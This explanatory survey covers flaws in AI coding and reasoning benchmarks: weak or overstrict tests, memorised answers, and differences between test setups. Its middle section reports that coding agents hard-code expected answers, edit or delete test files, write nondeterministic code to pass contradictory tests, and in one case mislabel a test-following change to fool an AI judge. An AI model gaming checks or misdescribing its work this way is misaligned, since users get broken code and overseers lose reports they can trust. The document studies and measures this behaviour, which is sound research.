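The audits covered different agents and used different standards, so the differences in the last column can't be attributed to better detection methods alone. Wu and colleagues decline to pool such figures for this reason. Earlier figures vary as well. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of 251 patches from one early agent, in which 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests.

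Wang and colleagues estimate that wrong patches raised their three agents' scores by about six percentage points. With Yu and colleagues' tests, the average score of the 30 submissions fell by 14.6 points and every submission changed rank. The leader's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place. Scores fell similarly on a sample of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, so difficult tasks do not necessarily have strong tests.

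The added tests could themselves be wrong. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' fix, and corrected those tests. Without those 53 tasks, the tests reject 15% of the patches instead of 19.8%.

Some of the remaining rejections also depend on how one interprets the task. One issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The developers' version converts the password to text first. Twenty-five agent patches don't, so they fail if someone has configured the password as a number. That is a weakness, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the issue doesn't mention such passwords.

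### Tests that reject correct fixes

A patch can behave differently from the developers' fix and still be right. In Wang and colleagues' study, 29.6% of passing patches behaved differently on some test, but only 28.6% of the 77 they inspected were certainly wrong. A benchmark whose tests require the developers' choices rejects correct patches and makes agents look worse than they are.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. The other is that models had seen some of the solutions in training. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82, so at least 16% of the whole benchmark is seriously flawed.

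In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests enforced one way of writing the fix. For instance, one issue is a request for Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to include type information in its diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, so a patch without a function of that name fails even if its diagrams are correct. In another 18.8%, the tests checked things that the description left out. A SymPy task describes one fault in a function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

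OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review flagged 27.4% of them, and human engineers flagged 34.1%. Overly strict tests were among the main problems, but the engineers also identified tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the most common fault in 9.4% of tasks.

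OpenAI's Verified audit looked only at tasks that a model often failed, where one would expect unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all tasks in both benchmarks. They asked two language models whether every reasonable correct fix would pass the tests, and flagged a task if both answered no. On tasks whose status was already known, this method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of Verified and 35% of Pro.

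The 30 best submissions solved 31% of the flagged Verified tasks on average and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might simply be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests wherever they required something the issue didn't specify. They reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the fix itself, and 61% now passed.

Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed now passed. Most of these patches came from five tasks. In four of those tasks, the patches Aggarwal and Hu inspected had fixed the reported case but missed a related one. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of rejected patches that were correct.

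Counting all of those patches as correct would add between 33 and 60 solved tasks to each submission, typically 45, or nine percentage points. Yu and colleagues' stronger tests lower scores by 14.6 points on average. The two errors therefore partly cancel in a total score, although the audits used submissions collected at different times and nobody has applied both corrections together. They don't cancel when comparing agents, since either correction alone changes the rank of nearly every submission, or when judging a single patch, which may have wrongly passed or failed.

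### Writing down what a fix must do

A complete specification would avoid both errors, because it would reject every wrong patch without requiring a correct one to be written in a particular way. Ma and colleagues produced formal specifications for all 500 Verified tasks, using each task's issue, developers' fix and tests. They note that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches the intent behind an informal description.

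Giving Claude Opus 4.8 the correct specification raised the share of tasks it solved from 85.0% to 95.1%. When the model wrote the specification itself, it did no better than without one. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and those that failed usually covered only part of the required behaviour.

In one of the benchmark's tasks, Matplotlib, a plotting library, sometimes cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the plot's limits from too few points. The correct specification requires the limits to enclose every point and each side to touch the outermost point in its direction. If it required only that the limits enclose every point, a patch could set enormous limits for every plot, making the histogram too small to read, and still come with a valid proof that it meets the specification.

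## AI coding agents that write for the tests

Agents working on SWE-bench never see the tests that decide their score. In everyday programming, they can usually see the tests, because a project's tests sit next to its code and agents run them to check their work. An agent may then write a program that passes the tests but doesn't do the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the system's designers didn't intend.

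Suppose the task is to tell whether a whole number from 1 to 1,000 is prime, and the tests that the agent can read use 7, 9, 31 and 100. Both of these programs pass:

```
def prime_stored(n):
    return {7: True, 9: False, 31: True, 100: False}.get(n)

def prime_heuristic(n):
    if n in (2, 3, 5, 7): return True
    return n > 1 and all(n % d != 0 for d in (2, 3, 5, 7))
```

`prime_stored` holds four answers and returns nothing for any other number. `prime_heuristic` tries only four divisors, so it is right for every number below 121 (11 × 11) but wrong on 63 of the 1,000. A heuristic works on many inputs without being correct in general, so this is a distribution-matched program.

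An evolutionary search arrives at a lookup table or a program fitted to the test distribution through many small random changes, and it receives only a score from the test cases. An AI coding agent can read the expected answers in the test file and write them all into a program at once. It may also be able to write the general algorithm, as any current model can for primes, so stored answers in its program don't show that it couldn't have written a general solver. If the agent can edit the test file, it can also change what counts as passing.

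### EvilGenie

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025, revised May 2026) measured how often agents do this on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. Each agent had ten minutes in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, a file of test cases with answers, and a script that ran them. It could read, edit or run any of these files. Gabor and colleagues held out 30% of each problem's test cases, up to a maximum of ten, without telling the agents.

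They tested OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To detect cheating, they used the hidden cases, a check for changes to the test files, and AI judges, which are language models that read the problem and the finished program and classify the program as a genuine attempt, a heuristic or a cheat. People then reviewed the programs that any of these methods had flagged.

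The table excludes nine problems whose tests were faulty or too strict. It combines the three agents' 435 programs for the other 145 problems, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Kind of program | Passed all cases | Passed only the visible cases | Failed visible cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Hard-coded answers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
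| Agent changed or deleted a test file | 6 | 0 | 0 |

None of the four programs with hard-coded answers passed the hidden cases. Two didn't pass the visible cases either, because the agent had stored only a few of the answers. Checking only passing programs for cheating would miss these.

Claude Code wrote 30 of the 31 heuristic programs. One kind solves small inputs by brute force and returns a fixed answer, such as 0, for all large ones, because 0 is usually right. Six heuristic programs passed the visible cases, and three also passed the hidden cases, which came from the same poorly chosen set.

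The hidden cases also made some honest work look suspect. Of the nine programs that passed the visible cases but failed a hidden one, four were genuine attempts. Three of these were too slow and one missed an edge case, and each of the four failed only one hidden case.

The file check flagged only Gemini, in six cases. In five, Gemini deleted the test script after its program had passed, apparently to tidy up, and in the sixth it edited the script. All six programs were correct.

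The AI judge did better than the hidden cases. On the 145 problems, GPT-5 missed no known hard-coding and wrongly flagged one genuine solution, which contained an adjustable setting. It also flagged the three heuristic programs that had passed every test. But the judges could be compared on only 12 confirmed cases of cheating, including those on the nine faulty problems. People reviewed 27 programs in all and only spot-checked the ones that nothing had flagged, so the judge may have missed some, and most of the heuristic labels come from the judge alone.

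Hard-coding was much more common on the nine faulty problems. Codex did it on four, Claude Code on three and Gemini on two. For some of these problems, the tests accept only one arbitrary answer out of several valid ones, so a program that isn't hard-coded has almost no chance of passing. Three of the nine hard-coded programs also passed the hidden cases.

Gabor and colleagues later tested more models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, in the same set-up. They found no significant trend over time across all developers, though the rate fell among successive Claude reasoning models. Newer models solve more of these problems honestly, so the behaviour may now occur on harder problems rather than less often.

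### Stored answers and heuristics

A larger inspection gives the same result for stored answers. In *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of output that earned high rewards. The reward was the fraction of tests passed, so it put the same pressure on the model that fitness puts on an evolved program.

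They then read 700 of a trained model's attempts at LiveCodeBench problems. Fifty-six contained hard-coded answers to sample cases, and another four returned a constant or a similarly trivial guess. Of these 60 programs, 59 failed the hidden tests. The one that passed also contained a correct general algorithm, so it didn't need its stored answers.

Hidden test cases therefore usually catch stored answers but often miss heuristics, both in agents' programs and in evolved ones. Ten random numbers from 1 to 1,000 would almost certainly expose `prime_stored`, but `prime_heuristic` has a 52% chance of passing all ten.

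### What happened when a benchmark got more cases

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, was for several years a standard benchmark of language models' programming ability. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764 with a system called EvalPlus. The system used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per exercise, made many small changes to them to produce more, and ran a reference program to get the correct outputs.

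GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's from 73.2% to 63.4%. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests now beat it. The models all wrote their programs from a description, without running the tests, so the failures were ordinary mistakes that the original tests had missed.

In one exercise, a program must return the elements that two lists share, in increasing order. ChatGPT's program sorted the shared elements and then converted the result to a set, a Python structure that doesn't keep its elements in order. Python happens to return many small sets of numbers in order, so the program passed every original test, but when both lists are 6, 8, 1, it returns 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

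The choice of test cases mattered more than their number. Liu and colleagues also built much smaller test sets by keeping the original tests and adding only those needed to meet a particular goal.

| Tests added to the original ones | Average tests per exercise | GPT-4's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| none | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| enough to run every branch that the full set runs | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| enough to catch the same planted faults | 11.4 | 82.9% |
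| enough to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| enough for all three goals | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| all new tests | 764 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per exercise, chosen because they had exposed real wrong programs, caught most of the wrong programs that 750 tests caught. Choosing tests that exposed planted faults worked less well, probably because models make other kinds of mistakes.

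The extra cases also exposed errors in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference programs. One program, which checks dates, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets, and none of the original tests had caught the error.

In a study of 41 contest problems, *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) found that tests written by an AI agent caught more wrong programs than five alternatives, including a generator modelled on EvalPlus, at every test budget. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of work on AI software, keeps a hidden test only if it rejects several deliberately wrong patches and a hollow patch, in which all the new functions exist but only report an error.

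### Hidden tests that combine features

For a large program, the hidden tests can be a different kind of test from the visible ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build 30 complete systems, from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The reference programs range from about 1,500 to 110,000 lines.

Each visible test checks one feature, and most hidden tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check separately that a program can join two tables, group rows and filter groups. A hidden test may do all three in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and the reference program passes both sets. The benchmark's main measure is

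gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Nearly all the agents had close to perfect visible scores, but their hidden scores varied widely. Models with lower scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest models had a gap. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the surrounding system selected which version of the program to develop further.

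In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 28 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, though length explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that as a system grows, the number of ways its features can interact increases much faster than the number of tests of single features.

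The clearest case of stored answers was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, recorded their outputs and put them in a 2,900-line table. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests, as an evolutionary search would have.

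Such exploits were rare. More often an agent wrote code for each feature separately, and the pieces didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, but an unfinished program can have such a gap without exploiting the tests. A small gap doesn't prove quality either, since a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

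Adding combined tests to the visible set had mixed results. On one database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler, it rose by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests at once. Longer searches didn't reliably help. In earlier experiments by the same team, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors and were scored on each program's speed when run alone. After 10 steps, the share of tasks with a better score was 26 points higher than the share that improved in a full workload. After 100 steps, the difference was 58 points.

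Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had checked it against a standard collection of over 900 C programs, and it handled them all correctly. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the failures came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The standard collection checks only that valid programs run correctly, so the gap came mostly from a kind of input that had been missing from development and had little to do with combining features.

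### Tests that contradict the task

A failed hidden test doesn't show whether an agent wrote for the visible tests or made a mistake. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by changing the visible tests so that no correct program can pass them. In the paper's example, the agent is asked for a function that recognises primes, but a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. If the program passes, the agent must have followed the test instead of the description.

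ImpossibleBench contains two altered versions of each of 103 problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One version changes a single expected answer, and the other adds a test that contradicts an existing one. The agents could read and edit the tests, but they were told not to modify them, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had been changed and 54% of those with contradictory tests, but only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with one changed answer. Claude models mostly edited the tests on SWE-bench. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including special cases and programs that gave different outputs for the same input on successive calls. Most reasoning from test results assumes that a program is deterministic, which these last programs were not.

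Cheating rates depended heavily on the instructions. On LiveCodeBench problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% under a looser instruction and 1% under the strict one. The wording made no significant difference on the original problems. When the agents could stop and ask for a person to step in, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

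*ImpossibleBench* measures whether an agent follows the tests or the description when the two disagree. It doesn't measure how often passing programs are wrong on ordinary tasks, where a correct program can pass and the agent has less reason to cheat. It also doesn't count agents that try to cheat and fail. Some passes are arguably good work, because, as Gabor and colleagues point out, a user may want a wrong test corrected, even though the benchmark's instructions forbade it.

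The two benchmarks also give very different rates for the same models. GPT-5 hard-coded answers on four of EvilGenie's nine faulty problems but on almost none of the altered LiveCodeBench problems when it had similar tools. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more likely to hard-code one valid answer out of several than an answer that is plainly wrong. With only nine problems, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

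Current models still hard-code answers to tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, November 2026) reported results for three Claude models on altered LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the three, passed 2 of 120. Every pass came from a special case, and none was on a problem with contradictory tests. Across all the runs, Ghosh collected 55 such programs. In 16 of them, the agent wrote the special case into its first version, before running any test. An agent can therefore hard-code without first failing repeatedly, unlike a search that learns about the tests only through its score.

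### How well AI judges read code

A judge that reads the program can detect a special case that no hidden test reaches. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models from 2025 detected 86–89% of the cheating attempts on altered LiveCodeBench problems, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench, where the changes are spread over several files.

The judge missed a case in which the agent was asked to stop Django, a web framework, from using an outdated name for a database setting. The altered test required the program to prefer the old name. The agent followed the test, contradicting the task, and described the result as backward compatibility. The judge accepted this explanation, so an agent's account of its work can mislead a judge even when the code contradicts the task.

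Ghosh's judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caught all 55 special cases. It also flagged 5 of 202 passes on unaltered problems, and in three of those the agent had fitted its code to a test that was wrong in the original benchmark. Fixed rules, such as searching the program for values copied from the tests, caught only 27 of the 55, because a special case can use a common value such as 0 or a condition that fits the test without copying its values. The programs were all short, so the result doesn't show that newer judges have overcome the difficulty with large ones.

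Some benchmarks plant shortcuts whose use a computer can detect, so they don't need a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this for 89 command-line tasks. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also plants opportunities to cheat, but it avoids impossible tasks because an agent may reasonably conclude that the task is broken and repair it. Its software category measures whether an agent looks for the existing fix in a project's history, rather than whether it hard-codes answers. Kimi K3 looked for the fix on 53% of tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

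These benchmarks create opportunities to cheat, so the cheating rates they report are poor estimates of how much cheating inflates an ordinary score. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, measures this inflation directly in its own scores. It gave zero to any attempt whose graded result depended on intentional cheating. This rule changed the scores of eight of the 2,912 attempts by fourteen models, since the other cheating attempts had already scored zero, and did not change the models' ranking.

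## Recalled answers and altered questions in AI benchmarks

An agent that copies expected answers from a test file leaves them in its program, where a reader can find them. A language model can also hold answers in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and a recalled answer then looks the same as a calculated one.

Training adjusts a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. Popular benchmarks and their answers are also on the web, and papers and forum posts repeat them. If a question and its answer occur many times in the training text, the model predicts that text better by learning to produce the answer straight after the question. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) note in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers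 commonly remove text that shares long runs of words with a benchmark. A reworded or translated copy can get past such a filter, and a large model has more than enough room to store what remains.

### What a model might have memorised

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, contains about 8,500 school arithmetic problems, 1,319 of them for testing. In one problem, James writes a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, and the question is how many pages he writes in a year. The answer is 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624.

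A model could get this right because it has memorized 624 as the answer to this question. It could instead have memorized the method, multiplying the pages, the friends, the letters per week and the weeks in a year, and apply it to whatever numbers it receives. Or it could be good at a wide range of short word problems, but only those that resemble GSM8K's, where nearly every number in the question belongs in the calculation. Different changes to the question expose each of these.

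| Question | Right answer | Stored answer | Stored solution | Skill in this format only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The original | 624 | right | right | right |
| 4 pages, 3 friends | 1,248 | wrong | right | right |
| 6 trays of 8 rolls, 35 sold, how many are left? | 13 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 4 pages, one of them in blue ink, 3 friends | 1,248 | wrong | may be wrong | may be wrong |

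In the last row, a model that expects every number to matter might leave out the blue page and answer 936.

A model with a stored answer is a lookup program, and one with skill in a single format is a distribution-matched program.

### Why difficulty has to match

The usual test for recall compares a model's score on the original questions with its score on altered or newly written ones. A drop is evidence of recall only if the new questions are no harder.

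If the letter problem is changed to 17 pages, 13 friends and nine letters a week to each, the same method still takes three multiplications, but the answer becomes 103,428. A model that has memorised nothing might get each multiplication right 99% of the time with small numbers and 95% of the time with larger ones. It would then solve the original version 97% of the time and the new one 86% of the time, an 11-point drop caused entirely by harder arithmetic.

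Even with matched questions, the size of the drop depends on how good the model is. Let r be the share of the original questions whose answers the model recalls, and s the share of unseen questions that it gets right. If the recalled questions are of average difficulty, its score on the originals is r + (1 − r)s, so the gap between originals and new questions is

r(1 − s)

A model that recalls 20% of the answers and solves 50% of unseen questions has a gap of 10 points. If it solved 95% of unseen questions, the gap would be 1 point, because it would have solved most of the recalled questions without recall. A small gap therefore means that recall adds little to the score, but the benchmark may still be in the training data.

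### GSM1k

Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had people write GSM1k, a new set of problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. The writers produced 2,108 problems, of which 1,375 passed the checks. The team then discarded more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205 problems.

They tested in several ways whether the new problems matched GSM8K. People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 of the new ones. Two language models trained on text older than GSM8K scored about the same on both sets. The last two checks are weak, because 14 people could easily miss a moderate difference in difficulty, and models that old are so poor at arithmetic that a difference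 would hardly show. Still, the small difference they found suggested that the new problems were slightly easier.

The worst models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. For a model that is right about 80% of the time, the difference between its scores on two sets of this size has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A gap of 2 or 3 points in a single model could therefore be luck, but 8 points is far too much. Picking out the worst of many models also exaggerates the gap, but Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse on the new problems at almost every size, which is hard to explain by chance.

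Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K's questions tended to have larger gaps, with a squared rank correlation of 0.36. A mismatch in difficulty would not produce that pattern, so this is separate evidence for recall. The correlation still leaves most of the variation between models unexplained.

The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations: the developers had filtered their training data more carefully, or the models could solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They leaned towards the second because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and the company seemed unlikely to have filtered the data for that model alone. The formula above also supports this explanation, since a strong model has a small gap even with the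 same contaminated data.

Even the models with large gaps did more than look up answers. Phi-2, a small model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them. If it solved 55%, the formula implies that it recalled the answers to about 13% of the original problems.

### GSM-Symbolic

Generating new problems from templates is faster than writing them by hand. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers a computer can replace. They generated 50 versions of each, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them. To keep the difficulty similar, they chose numbers from ranges close to those in the original test.

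Average scores fell for all the models, though negligibly for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. New numbers caused larger drops than new names. Scores also varied between sets. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues found it notable that scores varied at all, since every version of a question needs the same reasoning steps. They suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

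The variation is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each question right, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst scores across 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. If it always solves 60 of the templates and gets the other 40 right half the time, the gap will be about 14 points. A range of 12 to 15 points is therefore expected from any model that makes occasional mistakes, whether they come from a wrong method or from slips in a correct one.

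The drop in average scores has a similar problem. The 50 new sets give a precise average, but the original questions are only one set of 100, so a model's score on them could be 4 points too high by luck. For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was above the centre of the new scores. If each model independently had an even chance of scoring above or below the centre, at least 21 would score above it about once in 2,200 tries. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than the generated versions, most models would score lower on the new sets even if they had memorised nothing. Mirzadeh and colleagues offer contamination as one possible explanation, but their data do not establish whether it is the right one.

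Their most striking result came from adding a clause that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer, like the blue ink. Performance fell by up to 65%, and giving the models several worked examples of the same question did not fix this. A drop that large is well beyond chance and has little to do with stored answers. It suggests that these models' skill depended on all the information in a question being useful.

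Templates can also miss recall that newly written questions would catch. As Zhang and colleagues point out, changing the numbers in a problem covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, and a model with a stored solution can solve all of those versions.

### Has the gap shrunk?

On school arithmetic, the gap had nearly closed for the strongest models by 2024. Top models scored over 95% on GSM8K that June, and a model whose real skill would earn 95% can gain at most 5 points from recall, even if it has memorised every answer. GSM1k also cannot be reused indefinitely, because Zhang and colleagues committed to publishing it by June 2025, and later models can train on it once it is public.

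The comparisons from 2026 use harder tasks, but their versions are less closely matched. The research group Epoch AI had models play Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy video game. The game is almost ten years old, so the training text contains plenty about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its runs at the basic difficulty and 17% at the highest. To see how much this depended on prior knowledge, the researchers also used the game's sequel, released in 2026. Astra won 35% of its runs at the sequel's highest difficulty.

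The sequel's highest difficulty is easier, so Astra's higher score there doesn't mean that prior knowledge was useless. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and 95% in the sequel, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 3.4. Multiplying Astra's odds by the same factor would raise its win rate from 17% to 41%. Its actual rate in the sequel was 35%, so knowing the original may have given it some advantage in that game, but the human figures are too rough to be sure. The comparison does show that Astra could play a game about which far less had been written.

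Companies that rank models have responded to the risk of recall by hiding more of their questions. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% over three versions, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Over the same updates, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 went from leading GPT-6 Astra 66 to 61 to tying with it at 53. The company also dropped a science test that had become too easy and added tests of command-line work and office automation, and Astra is strong at both. These changes in content could explain the whole shift, so the shift doesn't establish that Fable had depended more on public questions.

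Unsolved problems are the freshest test questions, because no text contains their answers. According to the company's announcement, as summarised by the blogger thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The model could not have recalled the answers, although it may well have adapted known methods, as physicists do. Two solutions show that it can sometimes solve such problems, but not how often.

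Recalled answers now seem to explain only a small part of leading models' high scores, at least where researchers have compared old questions with new ones. Contamination still occurs, and it was one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified. Recall can still add many points on tasks that a model cannot yet solve without it.

### Chollet's argument and the ARC tests

New questions in a familiar format don't show whether a model can do anything outside that format. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. A lookup table is the extreme case of such skill. Chollet proposed instead to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior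 knowledge and practice.

To do this, a test needs tasks that the system's developers could not have prepared for, and it should require only knowledge that nearly everyone has. Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on grids of coloured cells. Each puzzle shows a few input grids with their outputs, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules depend on simple ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep some puzzles hidden.

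Here is a much smaller puzzle of the same sort, with numbers for colours:

```
1 0 0  ->  0 0 1
0 2 2  ->  2 2 0
3 0 4  ->  ?
```

Reversing the row gives 4 0 3, but moving the first cell to the end also fits both examples and gives 0 4 3. As in programming by example, the solver has to choose among the rules that fit. A good puzzle includes enough examples to leave only one natural choice.

Hiding the puzzles prevents a model from recalling stored answers, but a developer can still generate thousands of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The resulting skill may not extend beyond coloured grids. The test's organisers, a non-profit called ARC Prize, have therefore replaced it twice. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder grid puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reported that, in December of that year, the best commercial model scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and the best of 15,154 competition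 entries scored 24%. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% at $0.50 per task.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try actions to find out what they do, work out the goal and then reach it. The player therefore has to collect the evidence that a grid puzzle would supply as examples, and the scoring takes account of how many actions this requires. People can solve every game. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it.

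### Two scores for one model

In July 2026, ARC Prize (2026) still described the games as easy for people and hard for AI. Four months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one setup and 70.3% with another. The table shows ARC Prize's figures for that model, the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol and their predecessor. thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* reproduces the figures for the two GPT-6.2 models, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives those for the predecessor. Each score is the model's best with that setup, shown next to the cost of the run.

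| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7%, $26,100 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9%, $5,500 | 98.2%, $1,500 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3%, $24,200 | 100%, $4,100 |

In the standard setup, the model can keep nothing between moves except the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, OpenAI's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses the record of the game when it gets too long. Neither setup gives the model any information about the games.

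The setup used to test a model can greatly change its score. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in ARC Prize's official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That score understated how well the model could work out a new game. OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures a model together with the software around it, and ARC Prize replied that a common setup without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

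The 100% figure is more informative about generality. The adapted setup preserves only what the model worked out during the same game, so it cannot supply stored answers. People also remember their own reasoning between moves, so this setup is closer to the conditions under which the public played. GPT-6 Astra's scores also support this view. It scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort in the adapted setup, but between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard one. It therefore probably lost most of those points because its notes were poor, and it could work out the rules of the games.

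The 70.3% measures how well a model does when it must decide what to write down, and it allows a comparison between companies. ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage under those conditions too. That seems reasonable, since much human work involves leaving notes good enough for someone to continue from, but writing such notes is a separate skill from learning a new game.

Records of play also suggest that GPT-6 Astra was working out the rules of each game. It described them in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves. In a third setup, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find routes in a maze game, extended the program when guards and patrols appeared, and checked its predictions against what happened. With the adapted setup, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

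A perfect score could still reflect skill in only one format. All the games are small and deterministic, with fixed goals, and the public ones have been available for practice since March. ARC Prize says that saturating the test does not prove general intelligence and that the games lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Chollet's argument also applies to the comparison with people, because a model that plays efficiently may have had far more practice at similar puzzles during training than any person has, and the test's action count does not include that practice.

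### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into a single index, on which GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie. It also tests models on work its own staff do, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. It had 11 such tasks in October 2026. Each model received about as much background as a new employee would and had one attempt at each task. Epoch's staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other.

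Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average, 17 percentage points less than Fable 5.2. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

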